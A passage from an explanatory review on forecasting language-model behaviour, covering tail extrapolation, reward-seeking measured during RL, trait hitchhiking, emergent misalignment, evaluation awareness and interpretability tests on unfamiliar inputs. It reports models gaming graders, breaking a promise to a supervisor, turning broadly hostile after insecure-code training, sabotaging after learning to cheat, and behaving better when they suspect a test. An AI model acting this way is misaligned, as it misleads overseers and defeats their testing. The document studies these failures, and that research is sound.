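They also tested whether a system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, could make it choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But developers most need the forecast for questions where no test prompt had pushed the unwanted choice above 50%, and there the errors were larger and closer together, at 14 and 18 points.

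A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough for some decisions, such as when a developer needs to know whether to expect a failure in the first week or hardly ever. But the forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and a line through ten points depends a lot on which prompts were sampled. The line also can't reveal a separate group of prompts that the sample missed. If one prompt in a million contains a hidden trigger, like the year 2024 for the model that wrote insecure code, the ten riskiest of a thousand ordinary prompts will almost certainly not reveal it.

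### Measuring a trait during training

The tail method applies to a finished model. Forecasting how the next model will behave requires knowing which habits training strengthens. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model answers a prompt several times, a grader scores the answers, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be another model or a program that checks the result.

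One possible outcome of training is reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing it, even against the user's wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model late in training that was asked for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

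Such a model is usually hard to spot, because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two conflict. They further trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's texts said that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) while the company's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's texts said the reverse. The "grader gap" is the share of answers with list comprehensions in the first copy minus the share in the second. If the shares are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the graders' preference, and a negative gap means that it tends to follow the leadership's.

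They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one RL run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap trended upwards over the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, the gap stayed small, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it had read about the grader, much more than it did for the early version.

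As expected, the gap was also larger in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, at 86 points against 33 for the original. The upward trend comes from a single run of one model. It suggests a direction for later runs, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more RL, but nobody has fitted a curve to the trend to predict how much.

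### Why a trait spreads

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the spread of a trait with an equation that George Price derived in 1970 for natural selection. Give every answer a trait score s, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the average score over the model's answers. One training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor ω. The change in T is then

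ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the answers that become more probable tend to have the trait. E is an average over the model's answers before the step, and Δs is the change in a given answer's score. For a trait judged from the text alone, Δs is zero, since a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Δs may not be zero for a trait that researchers measure from the activations, because training can change how the network represents it.

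Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 equally likely answers flatter the user, and 15 of those are correct. Of the other 80, 40 are correct. The grader rewards only correctness, and a training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.09 and of each wrong one by 0.89. Flattery then rises from 20% to 15% × 1.09 + 5% × 0.89 = 20.8%, although nobody rewarded it. Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker. If training continued this way until every answer was correct, flattery would reach 15/55, or 27%.

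They tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the grader rewarded only correct answers. The researchers varied how often the hints were right during training, then measured how much wrong hints swayed the model's answers. After training, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, and the equation closely matched the change.

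In this experiment, following the hint could itself earn reward, so the trait did not spread only by accompanying other rewarded behaviour. Each question had four options, so a hint that was right half the time was more reliable than guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time.

The close agreement is also less impressive because the equation is true by definition. Calculating ω requires the model's probabilities before and after the training step, and by then the researchers could measure the trait directly. The experiment shows that sampled answers are enough to estimate the covariance accurately, which is useful for auditing a run as it happens. Using the estimate as a forecast requires assuming that the link between the trait and reward will stay the same in later steps.

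*Physics of RL*, an essay with a deliberately simple model of reward-seeking, goes further towards a forecast. In *Physics of RL*, the average reward in one training environment (a type of task) is

p·r + (1 − p)·l

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, r is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Training can raise the total by increasing p or by improving the local skill l.

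Suppose p = 0.001, r = 0.6 and l = 0.4, and measure both p and l in log-odds. The slope of the total with respect to p is p(1 − p)(r − l), or about 0.0002. With respect to l, it is (1 − p)·l(1 − l), or about 0.24. If both are equally easy to learn, training pushes the local skill 1,200 times as strongly. The skill will catch up with reward-seeking long before reward-seeking becomes common.

Suppose there are 1,200 such environments, and that the habit of thinking about reward carries over fully between them while local skills don't carry over at all. Then all the environments push on the same p, each local skill gets a push from only one, and the two pushes are equally strong. In this model, more varied training therefore favours reward-seeking. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail, and the boundary between where it does and doesn't is nearly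 a straight line on a log-log plot.

The essay describes its assumptions as unrealistic. It assumes, for instance, that each answer either is or isn't reward-seeking. The argument also applies to any habit that helps in many environments, including both checking one's work and seeking power.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it on different RL pipelines. The paper too predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

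A developer can make this forecast before training starts, because they already know how varied the environments are. But it predicts only a direction. Predicting the final level of reward-seeking would, at least in the simple model, require good estimates of how common the habit is at the start, how much it helps and how well it transfers.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. When they asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes praised dictators, gave harmful advice or said that AI should enslave humanity. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

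Hardly anyone expected this result. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. Loss and benchmark scores would have given a forecaster no reason to expect them either.

In one of the team's control experiments, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, and the broad misconduct did not appear. The misconduct therefore apparently depended on what the examples implied about the character of whoever was answering, rather than on the code itself. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks became more likely to deceive and sabotage elsewhere, but the effect was much weaker if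 the prompt had told them that cheating was acceptable.

Soubki and colleagues suggest hitchhiking as the mechanism. This can hardly be wrong as an account of what happened, because if hostile answers became more common, training must have raised their probability, and the covariance in the Price equation will be positive. But it doesn't explain why training on code made hostile answers to questions about dictators more likely. How a change spreads from one kind of prompt to another depends on which behaviours share weights or representations inside the network, and the equation has no term for this. Researchers could have used the equation to detect emergent misalignment early in a training run if they had thought to measure hostility on unrelated questions, but they could not have used it to predict the misalignment from the training data.

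Researchers have since come to expect this kind of spread and even use it. OpenAI used RL to train models on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness, and the models' behaviour improved on a wide range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. Researchers can therefore use the rule of thumb that conduct spreads to predict the direction of an effect, but its size varies from model to model for reasons nobody has established.

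Traits can also spread through training data without being visible in it. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Evans, describes how a student model trained on another model's outputs may pick up unwanted traits even after the visibly problematic outputs have been removed. The effect may appear in one student model and not in another. A forecaster who scores each training example for the trait would find nothing and predict no change.

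"Sycophancy" and "misalignment" may be the wrong variables. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues for describing models by the computations that influence their actions and that training strengthens or weakens, because this vocabulary would fit the training process better. That may be right, but such descriptions would also be closer to the mechanism, and someone would still have to show that they predict the next unexpected behaviour.

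### When the model suspects a test

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. Jones and colleagues state that their method assumes test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the two differ. A representative sample of inputs would be enough to justify the assumption for older kinds of software, but it may not be for a language model, which can notice that it is being tested and act differently.

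The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

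The 96% measures only how often models consider that they might be in a test, not how often this changes their behaviour. The thought can also be vague. OpenAI, which calls reasoning about oversight outside the prompt's scenario "metagaming", observes that models may use "evaluation" and "training" more or less interchangeably, or waver between beliefs.

If suspicion does change behaviour, though, the error can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate is 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5%, or about 0.3%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real conversations, the true rate in use is about 4.5%, which is 15 times as high. A larger test of the same kind would only measure the 0.3% more precisely. The tail method would also underestimate the true rate, because it would extrapolate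 from elicitation probabilities that are too low.

Reward-seeking makes it harder to predict a model's conduct from its test scores. A model that behaves honestly because it believes a grader is rewarding honesty will do well on honesty tests, but we can't tell from its score what it will do when it believes nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training against misbehaviour may teach such a model only what graders reward.

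In the invented example, the tester could look only at the 4% of cases in which the model shows no suspicion. Out of 10,000 test cases, that leaves 400 with about 20 incidents, enough for a rough estimate of the 5% rate. But this works only if the model always states its suspicion, and Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without stating them. The cases without suspicion may also differ in other ways, such as having simpler tasks.

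Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real past conversations, or keep estimating elicitation probabilities after release, as Jones and colleagues suggest. Both bring the tested prompts closer to real ones, but neither helps with a situation that has never come up before. Researchers can also check the model's activations for signs of suspicion that don't appear in its output.

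## Experiments on unfamiliar inputs: do internals predict better than outputs?

Models that pass the same test can behave differently on other inputs. Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the test don't determine which of many possible models a training run will produce. Several teams have tested whether a model's internals predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs better than its test scores do.

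### Fifty image classifiers that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

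This differs from the more familiar failure in which every model learns the same mistake from the training data. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks predict the diagnosis in the training photographs, so any accurate model trained on them would probably use the marks. In an underspecified task, the copies make different mistakes. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images, but on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

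D'Amour's team found a similar spread in 100 versions of BERT, an early language model. All were about equally good at rating how similar two sentences are, but some linked professions to gender much more strongly than others. The correlation between a version's associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

### How a sloppy direction decides behaviour elsewhere

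An epidemic model from the same paper connects underspecification with sloppiness. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate well but constrain β and D individually only weakly. For example, the growth rate is 0.1 per day both when β = 1.1 per day and D = 1 day and when β = 0.15 per day and D = 20 days.

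The two settings fit the early data equally well, but they predict very different peaks. In this model, the share of the population infected at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R

where R = βD is the number of people each case infects at the start. The first setting gives R = 1.1 and a peak of 0.4% of the population. The second gives R = 3 and a peak of 30%. The growth rate is the stiff direction. Moving along the sloppy direction hardly changes the early counts but can change the peak 70-fold. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting software started.

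The random seed has a similar role in training a neural network. It helps determine where the network ends up along directions that the training data don't constrain, and some of those directions affect its predictions on pixelated images. Even if the predictions of image classifiers occupy few dimensions on their training data, the classifiers may disagree on other data.

### Later evidence on random seeds

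Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, deliberately looked for such differences by training several networks together and penalising them for responding to the same features of an image. On questions about pictures, they obtained three models that gave identical answers to most familiar questions but relied on different visual clues. They argue that accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the best model for unfamiliar data without further assumptions about the task.

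Variation between seeds also makes it harder to show that one method beats another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons in medical imaging where the seed alone shifts each model's score by about one point. A one-point lead was weak evidence, however large the test set. A researcher would need a lead of more than three points to be confident that one method was better.

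For language models, scale seems to reduce the differences between seeds on ordinary text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds per size. Training went similarly in all but a few outlier runs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. Models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, so scale may help least with unusual inputs.

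The larger image classifiers that D'Amour's team tested also point to this limit. They were 46% accurate on images with very low contrast, compared with 9% for ResNet-50, but their accuracy varied more between copies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.8. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reported the same problem in small transformers trained to carry out a calculation without writing down the steps. Across random seeds, models that succeeded on familiar inputs did not always succeed on unfamiliar ones.

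Models that behave alike may also be organised differently. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared the smallest Pythia models across seeds and found that they learned to interpret ambiguous words at similar points in training, but the attention heads most involved were in different layers. A forecaster who wants to use a model's internals therefore has to search each model for the relevant kind of pattern, because its location can vary.

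### Counting brackets or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. As in Wang and Murfet's experiment, two rules fitted the training data perfectly: a counting rule, which requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a nesting rule, which also requires them to nest correctly. The researchers created this ambiguity on purpose, then tried to predict which rule the models would follow on unseen data.

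Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. To find out which rule a model had learned, Li and colleagues gave it 1,000 new strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as `())(()`. A model that counts should accept all of them, and one that checks nesting should reject them all.

The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). For each combination, the researchers trained 15 models with different starting weights and orders of the data. All the models got at least 99% of familiar strings right. On the new strings, 66 models accepted everything, and 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 judged each string only by its first bracket. They could not have used this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have caused many mistakes. The rest fell in between. In the most extreme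 case, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data changed the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

To predict these differences, Li and colleagues examined the models' attention on familiar strings. An attention head gives each position in the string a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that position. The researchers looked at the weights at the end of the string, where the model makes its decision. They call a position a violation if the string up to and including that position has more closing than opening brackets. In `())(()`, only the third position is a violation.

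A head tracks violations on a string if some cut-off separates its weights on violations from its weights on all other positions. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. They could find these heads without using any of the new strings, because many of the strings that a model learned to reject in training contain violations.

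Hierarchical heads were a good sign that a model had learned nesting. Of the two- and three-layer models with one, 96% rejected more than half of the new strings. But 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no such head, so lacking one was weaker evidence that a model had not learned nesting.

### Predicting the rule in models held back from the analysis

Li and colleagues also tested how well hierarchical heads predict the rule in held-out models, compared with five general attention statistics, such as the largest weight, and with the settings used to build and train the model. They scored each predictor by AUC-ROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model that nests than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

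| Information used | Held-out models chosen at random | Held-out models that share a depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When models were chosen at random, their settings predicted the rule better than their internals did. For example, one-layer models never learned nesting, so a forecaster who knew each model's depth could rule out nesting for a third of the models without examining their internals.

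For the last column, the researchers held out all 30 models with the same depth and weight decay. Unsurprisingly, the settings predicted little better than chance, since these models differed only in their random seeds and their number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect on the rule. The attention patterns still gave an AUC-ROC of about 0.74, so they contained some information about the seed's effect on the rule that a forecaster could not get from the familiar test or the settings.

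Running the models on a few strings like `())(()` would have answered the question more directly. Internals are most useful when nobody has thought of the unfamiliar inputs that matter, but this experiment didn't test that case. Li and colleagues looked for heads that track violations because they knew that nesting was one of the possible rules. The predictor based on general attention statistics didn't use the definition of nesting, but it learned from other models whose answers to the new strings were known. The results are good evidence that the internals contain the information, but not that someone who didn't know the possible rules would have found it.

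### Seventy-nine models that turn statements into questions

The second population in the study was 79 language models with about 19 million parameters each, which differed essentially only in their random seed. They learned to turn English statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, because these were always the same word in the training sentences.

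The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, but they split into two groups on sentences like this one.

Li and colleagues looked for a head that puts more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences, and 59 models had one. Predictions based on this head had an AUC-ROC of 0.76 on held-out models, compared with 0.72 for predictions based on general attention statistics.

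Knowing whether a model had the head improved predictions only modestly. The published figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models (67%) mostly used the main-clause rule. The share was 76% among models with the head and about 40% among those without it. One likely reason for the modest gain is that the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in every familiar sentence, so a head that attends to it might be following either rule. In the bracket task, by contrast, the familiar strings contained violations that a head could track.

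### Heads that work against the rule they predict

A head that tracks violations should help the model reject strings that contain them. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket models attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any tracking, and reran the models on the new strings.

The effect of removing the attention patterns depended on how the head tracked violations. Some heads always attended more to violations than to other positions. Removing the patterns from models with these heads made the models reject fewer of the new strings, so the patterns had been supporting the nesting rule. Other heads, which the researchers call sign-matching, attend to violations only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise attend to the rest of the string. The new strings all end with equal counts, so a sign-matching head normally attends to the positions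 that look fine. Removing the patterns from models with these heads made the models reject more of the new strings. The sign-matching heads had therefore been interfering with the nesting rule, even though their presence was just as good a sign that a model would follow it.

Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% also had sign-matching ones. Replacing the attention patterns with their average over the data, or changing one head at a time, gave the same overall result. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded parts, made them more common.

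In the question-forming models, removing the predictive heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 models remained perfect on familiar ones. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, rather than as a general rule.

The experiment also shows that researchers who test explanations only on familiar inputs can underestimate how much a mechanism matters. Removing the attention patterns in the bracket models lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on the new strings. The effects on the two kinds of string had a correlation of only 0.24. Li and colleagues think the models may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but are less reliable elsewhere. A quarter of the sign-matching heads changed their behaviour on the new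 strings and consistently favoured violations.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked with a much larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a different kind of forecast. They wanted to predict whether the model's answer to a particular prompt was right. They used five tasks:

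- finding the name that appears only once in a sentence
- judging whether a price lies within a given range
- naming the country that a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know anything about Harry Potter.

For each task, Huang and colleagues changed the prompts in two ways that didn't affect the correct method of solving it. For example, they changed the currency symbol or added typing errors in the price task, and added a distracting fifth option to the exam questions. The model made more mistakes on the altered prompts, and Huang and colleagues tested which methods could still distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

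The simplest method uses confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Another common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes some of the model's activations and estimates the chance that the answer is right. Neither method requires knowing how the model solves the task.

Counterfactual simulation, which Huang and colleagues introduced, does require this. It starts with an algorithm that earlier researchers found for the task, and with the location of the algorithm's main variable in the network. For example, to name a city's country, the model retrieves the country and then writes it. The retrieved country is in the activations at the last token of the city's name, around layers 13 and 14. Huang and colleagues locate it more precisely by searching for the directions in those activations that make interchange interventions work on familiar prompts.

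Suppose the model reads an unusual prompt about Lyon and answers "France". The researcher copies the country activations from this run into a run on a familiar prompt about Lima, which the model had correctly placed in Peru. If the output changes from "Peru" to "France", the model had retrieved France for Lyon in its usual way. The researcher repeats this with k familiar prompts and calculates

score = (number of runs whose output changes to "France") / k

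Now suppose the prompt begins with two example cities in Suriname, and the model answers "Suriname" for Lyon as well. If it was repeating the examples, the country activations for Lyon may still represent France. In that case, copying them into the other runs won't produce "Suriname", so the score is low and the researcher suspects a mistake. The method needs neither the correct answer nor examples of wrong answers to learn from.

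Huang and colleagues tested this kind of prompt, using example cities from various countries. The table shows the AUC-ROC for the best versions of confidence and counterfactual simulation, which measures how well each separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Country of the example cities | Correct answers | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
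| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Confidence became less informative when the model started making more mistakes, while counterfactual simulation stayed equally reliable. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten kinds of altered prompt in the main experiment, and it improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. When the researchers replaced ordinary names with those of ancient Chinese poets, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.77 for confidence.

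On familiar prompts, looking inside the model helped less. For MMLU, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence 0.810. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little anyone knows about the mechanism. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the only shared step they could check was how the model selects one of the listed options. That partial knowledge did help when they added the distracting option "The correct answer is A", with counterfactual simulation scoring 0.81 and confidence 0.77.

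The method can flag answers that are probably wrong, but it can't forecast behaviour on prompts that nobody has written, because it needs both the unfamiliar prompt and the model's answer to it. It also needs several extra runs of the model for every answer. Huang and colleagues got good results with a 13-billion-parameter model on familiar questions about cities, but they did not apply the method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama because it would have taken too much computation.

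### Does a predictive feature have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the most reliable features are those the model uses to reach its answer. Many activations predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but few still did on altered ones, and those few were mostly in places where interventions changed the answer. Li and colleagues, by contrast, predicted behaviour from heads that had no effect on it or worked against it.

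The results are compatible because the two teams compared different things. Huang's team compared many answers from one model, and a feature can reveal which answers came from the usual mechanism only if it is connected to that mechanism. Li's team compared many models on the same strings, and a by-product of training can indicate which rule a model has learned even if the model doesn't use that by-product. They give an example from genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers. Dyeing someone's hair wouldn't change that response, but hair colour still helps to predict it.

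Activations that affect a model's output don't always help predict whether that output is right. Huang and colleagues found some in early layers that had a strong effect but little predictive value, probably because the model computes them easily whether its answer is right or wrong. In earlier experiments, several explanations passed the same causal tests, so Huang's team suggests preferring the one that best predicts the model's mistakes.

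To discover that a by-product goes with a rule, researchers need many comparable models, including some that follow the rule and some that don't, but developers of leading models train only a few. When many related models exist, researchers may not need internals at all. For instance, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* that the best way to predict how training one trait would affect others was to run the same experiment on different models.

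Researchers can study a causal mechanism in a single model, but they must first find it, and it may not work the same way on new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2024 experiment on a feature that made a model refuse requests. Researchers had identified the feature from chat conversations, and it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Counterfactual simulation partly avoids this problem because it checks whether the mechanism is at work on each new prompt.

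### Tests on larger models in 2026

Most recent comparisons on larger models use probes instead of a known algorithm, and they don't consistently favour internals. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), confidence detected false statements better than probes did in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters. *Legible Failures* (2026) found the opposite in a task where models had to track who had which obligation in a text. A probe trained once beat confidence in all six models under three kinds of change to the input, by 0.10 on average.

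*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) offers a partial explanation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, methods based on the output did about as well as guessing, with an AUC-ROC between 0.44 and 0.64, while probes of the model's internals reached 0.80 to 0.94. The two were about equally good on ordinary question sets. A model that has learned a misconception gives the wrong answer with high probability, so its confidence provides no warning. Internals may therefore be most useful when a model is confidently wrong.

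Probes are also less reliable on unfamiliar data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems reached an AUC-ROC of only 0.63 on an easier set. A version that describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed collection of examples reached 0.75. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks were a useful addition to classifiers that read the text, but unfamiliar kinds of input remained difficult for both.

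A coarse description of a network's internals can work better than a detailed one. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) compared error detectors that use all the activations with detectors that use only how much the activations vary from layer to layer. On data unlike their training data, the detectors using all the activations lost about 22% of their AUC-ROC, while the detectors using only the variation lost about 12%. The full activations contain more detail about particular tasks, which makes it easier for a detector to learn patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

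Asking a model to explain itself is no substitute for examining its internals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps another model predict how its answer will change when the prompt changes. The explanations did not improve the predictions, even for a model with 397 billion parameters. After training meant to improve the explanations, they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

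It is unclear how far the results from small tasks carry over to leading models. Li and colleagues expect single attention heads and random seeds to matter less in larger models, but not to stop mattering. Researchers also rarely know in advance which rules a large model might have learned. More varied training data can remove some of the ambiguity. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), small models learned a rule about the roles that words play in a pattern. If the training data had only 100 different words and each always had the same role, the models failed when the researchers reversed the roles. With a larger vocabulary, they succeeded. The rules a language model learns from hugely varied text may therefore depend less on chance than those a bracket classifier learns, at least when the text illustrates the rules in many ways.

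The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a contest that began in 2026, tests the idea on some of the best open models for olympiad mathematics. Participants get a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as different side lengths for a triangle. They have to predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. They can use the model's weights and activations as well as its output probabilities, so the contest doesn't favour internals.

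The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, in a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69% of the time. Both figures varied by 7 to 10 points between parts of a small sample, so the difference between the methods is uncertain. Neither method relied on an explanation of how the model solves the problems. The organisers scheduled the final ranking for December 2026.

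## The argument about what interpretability should aim for

Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability have hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, until they could say what every part does. The evidence on sloppiness suggests an argument that forecasters don't need this:

1. Neural networks are sloppy. Their predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of weights and hardly at all on the rest.
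2. The forecasts that matter depend on the same few combinations.
3. Coarse variables, such as loss, capability factors and measured traits, track those combinations.
4. A forecaster therefore doesn't need to know the full mechanism.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it concerns only forecasting. To conclude that researchers should give up on reverse-engineering, one would also have to show that it has no other use.

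### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is well supported for the inputs researchers have tested. Its weak point is the word "few", because the spectrum of a trained network has no gap, so the count depends on the chosen cutoff. A direction that looks flat on average text can also matter a great deal for arithmetic.

Premise 2 is the weakest, because it holds for average loss on familiar text but can fail completely for rare behaviour. Suppose a parameter s affects a model only on prompts that contain a certain trigger, where it sets the log-odds that the model sabotages some code. Its true value is 0, so the chance of sabotage on those prompts is 50%. Each prompt with the trigger adds 0.25 to the Fisher information about s, and every other prompt adds nothing. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test on a million random prompts yields a total of about 0.25. The standard deviation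 of s is 1/√0.25 = 2, so the range within one standard deviation of 0 covers chances of sabotage from 12% to 88%.

A thousand prompts that all contain the trigger would yield 250 and reduce the uncertainty to about 1.6 percentage points. The same parameter is sloppy in the first test and stiff in the second, but running the second requires knowing the trigger.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on how developers train their models. Knowledge and reasoning scores rose together as long as model size drove both, but stopped rising together once developers trained models to reason at length. Prediction also requires choosing the right variable to measure beforehand. Before the experiments on emergent misalignment, hardly anyone would have measured hostility in a model trained on insecure code.

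The argument therefore works for average behaviour on familiar inputs but fails for rare acts under untested conditions. That failure doesn't show that reverse-engineering would succeed, since both approaches might miss the same act.

### The comparison with biology

One result from biology counts against partial explanations. In the simulated test on the cell-signalling model, knowing 23 of 24 reaction rates precisely still left the prediction useless. If neural networks are similar, a researcher could explain most of one and still predict little about its behaviour.

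*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article by Hendrycks and Hiscott for AI Frontiers, describes a 2023 attempt to explain how Chinchilla does one task. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to be responsible. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

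But a biologist who lacks the 24th rate has to guess it, while a researcher can leave a part of a network running without being able to explain it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that nothing about a network's training is hidden from the people who run it. They argue that the obstacle is complexity, because the design, the data and the update rule all interact.

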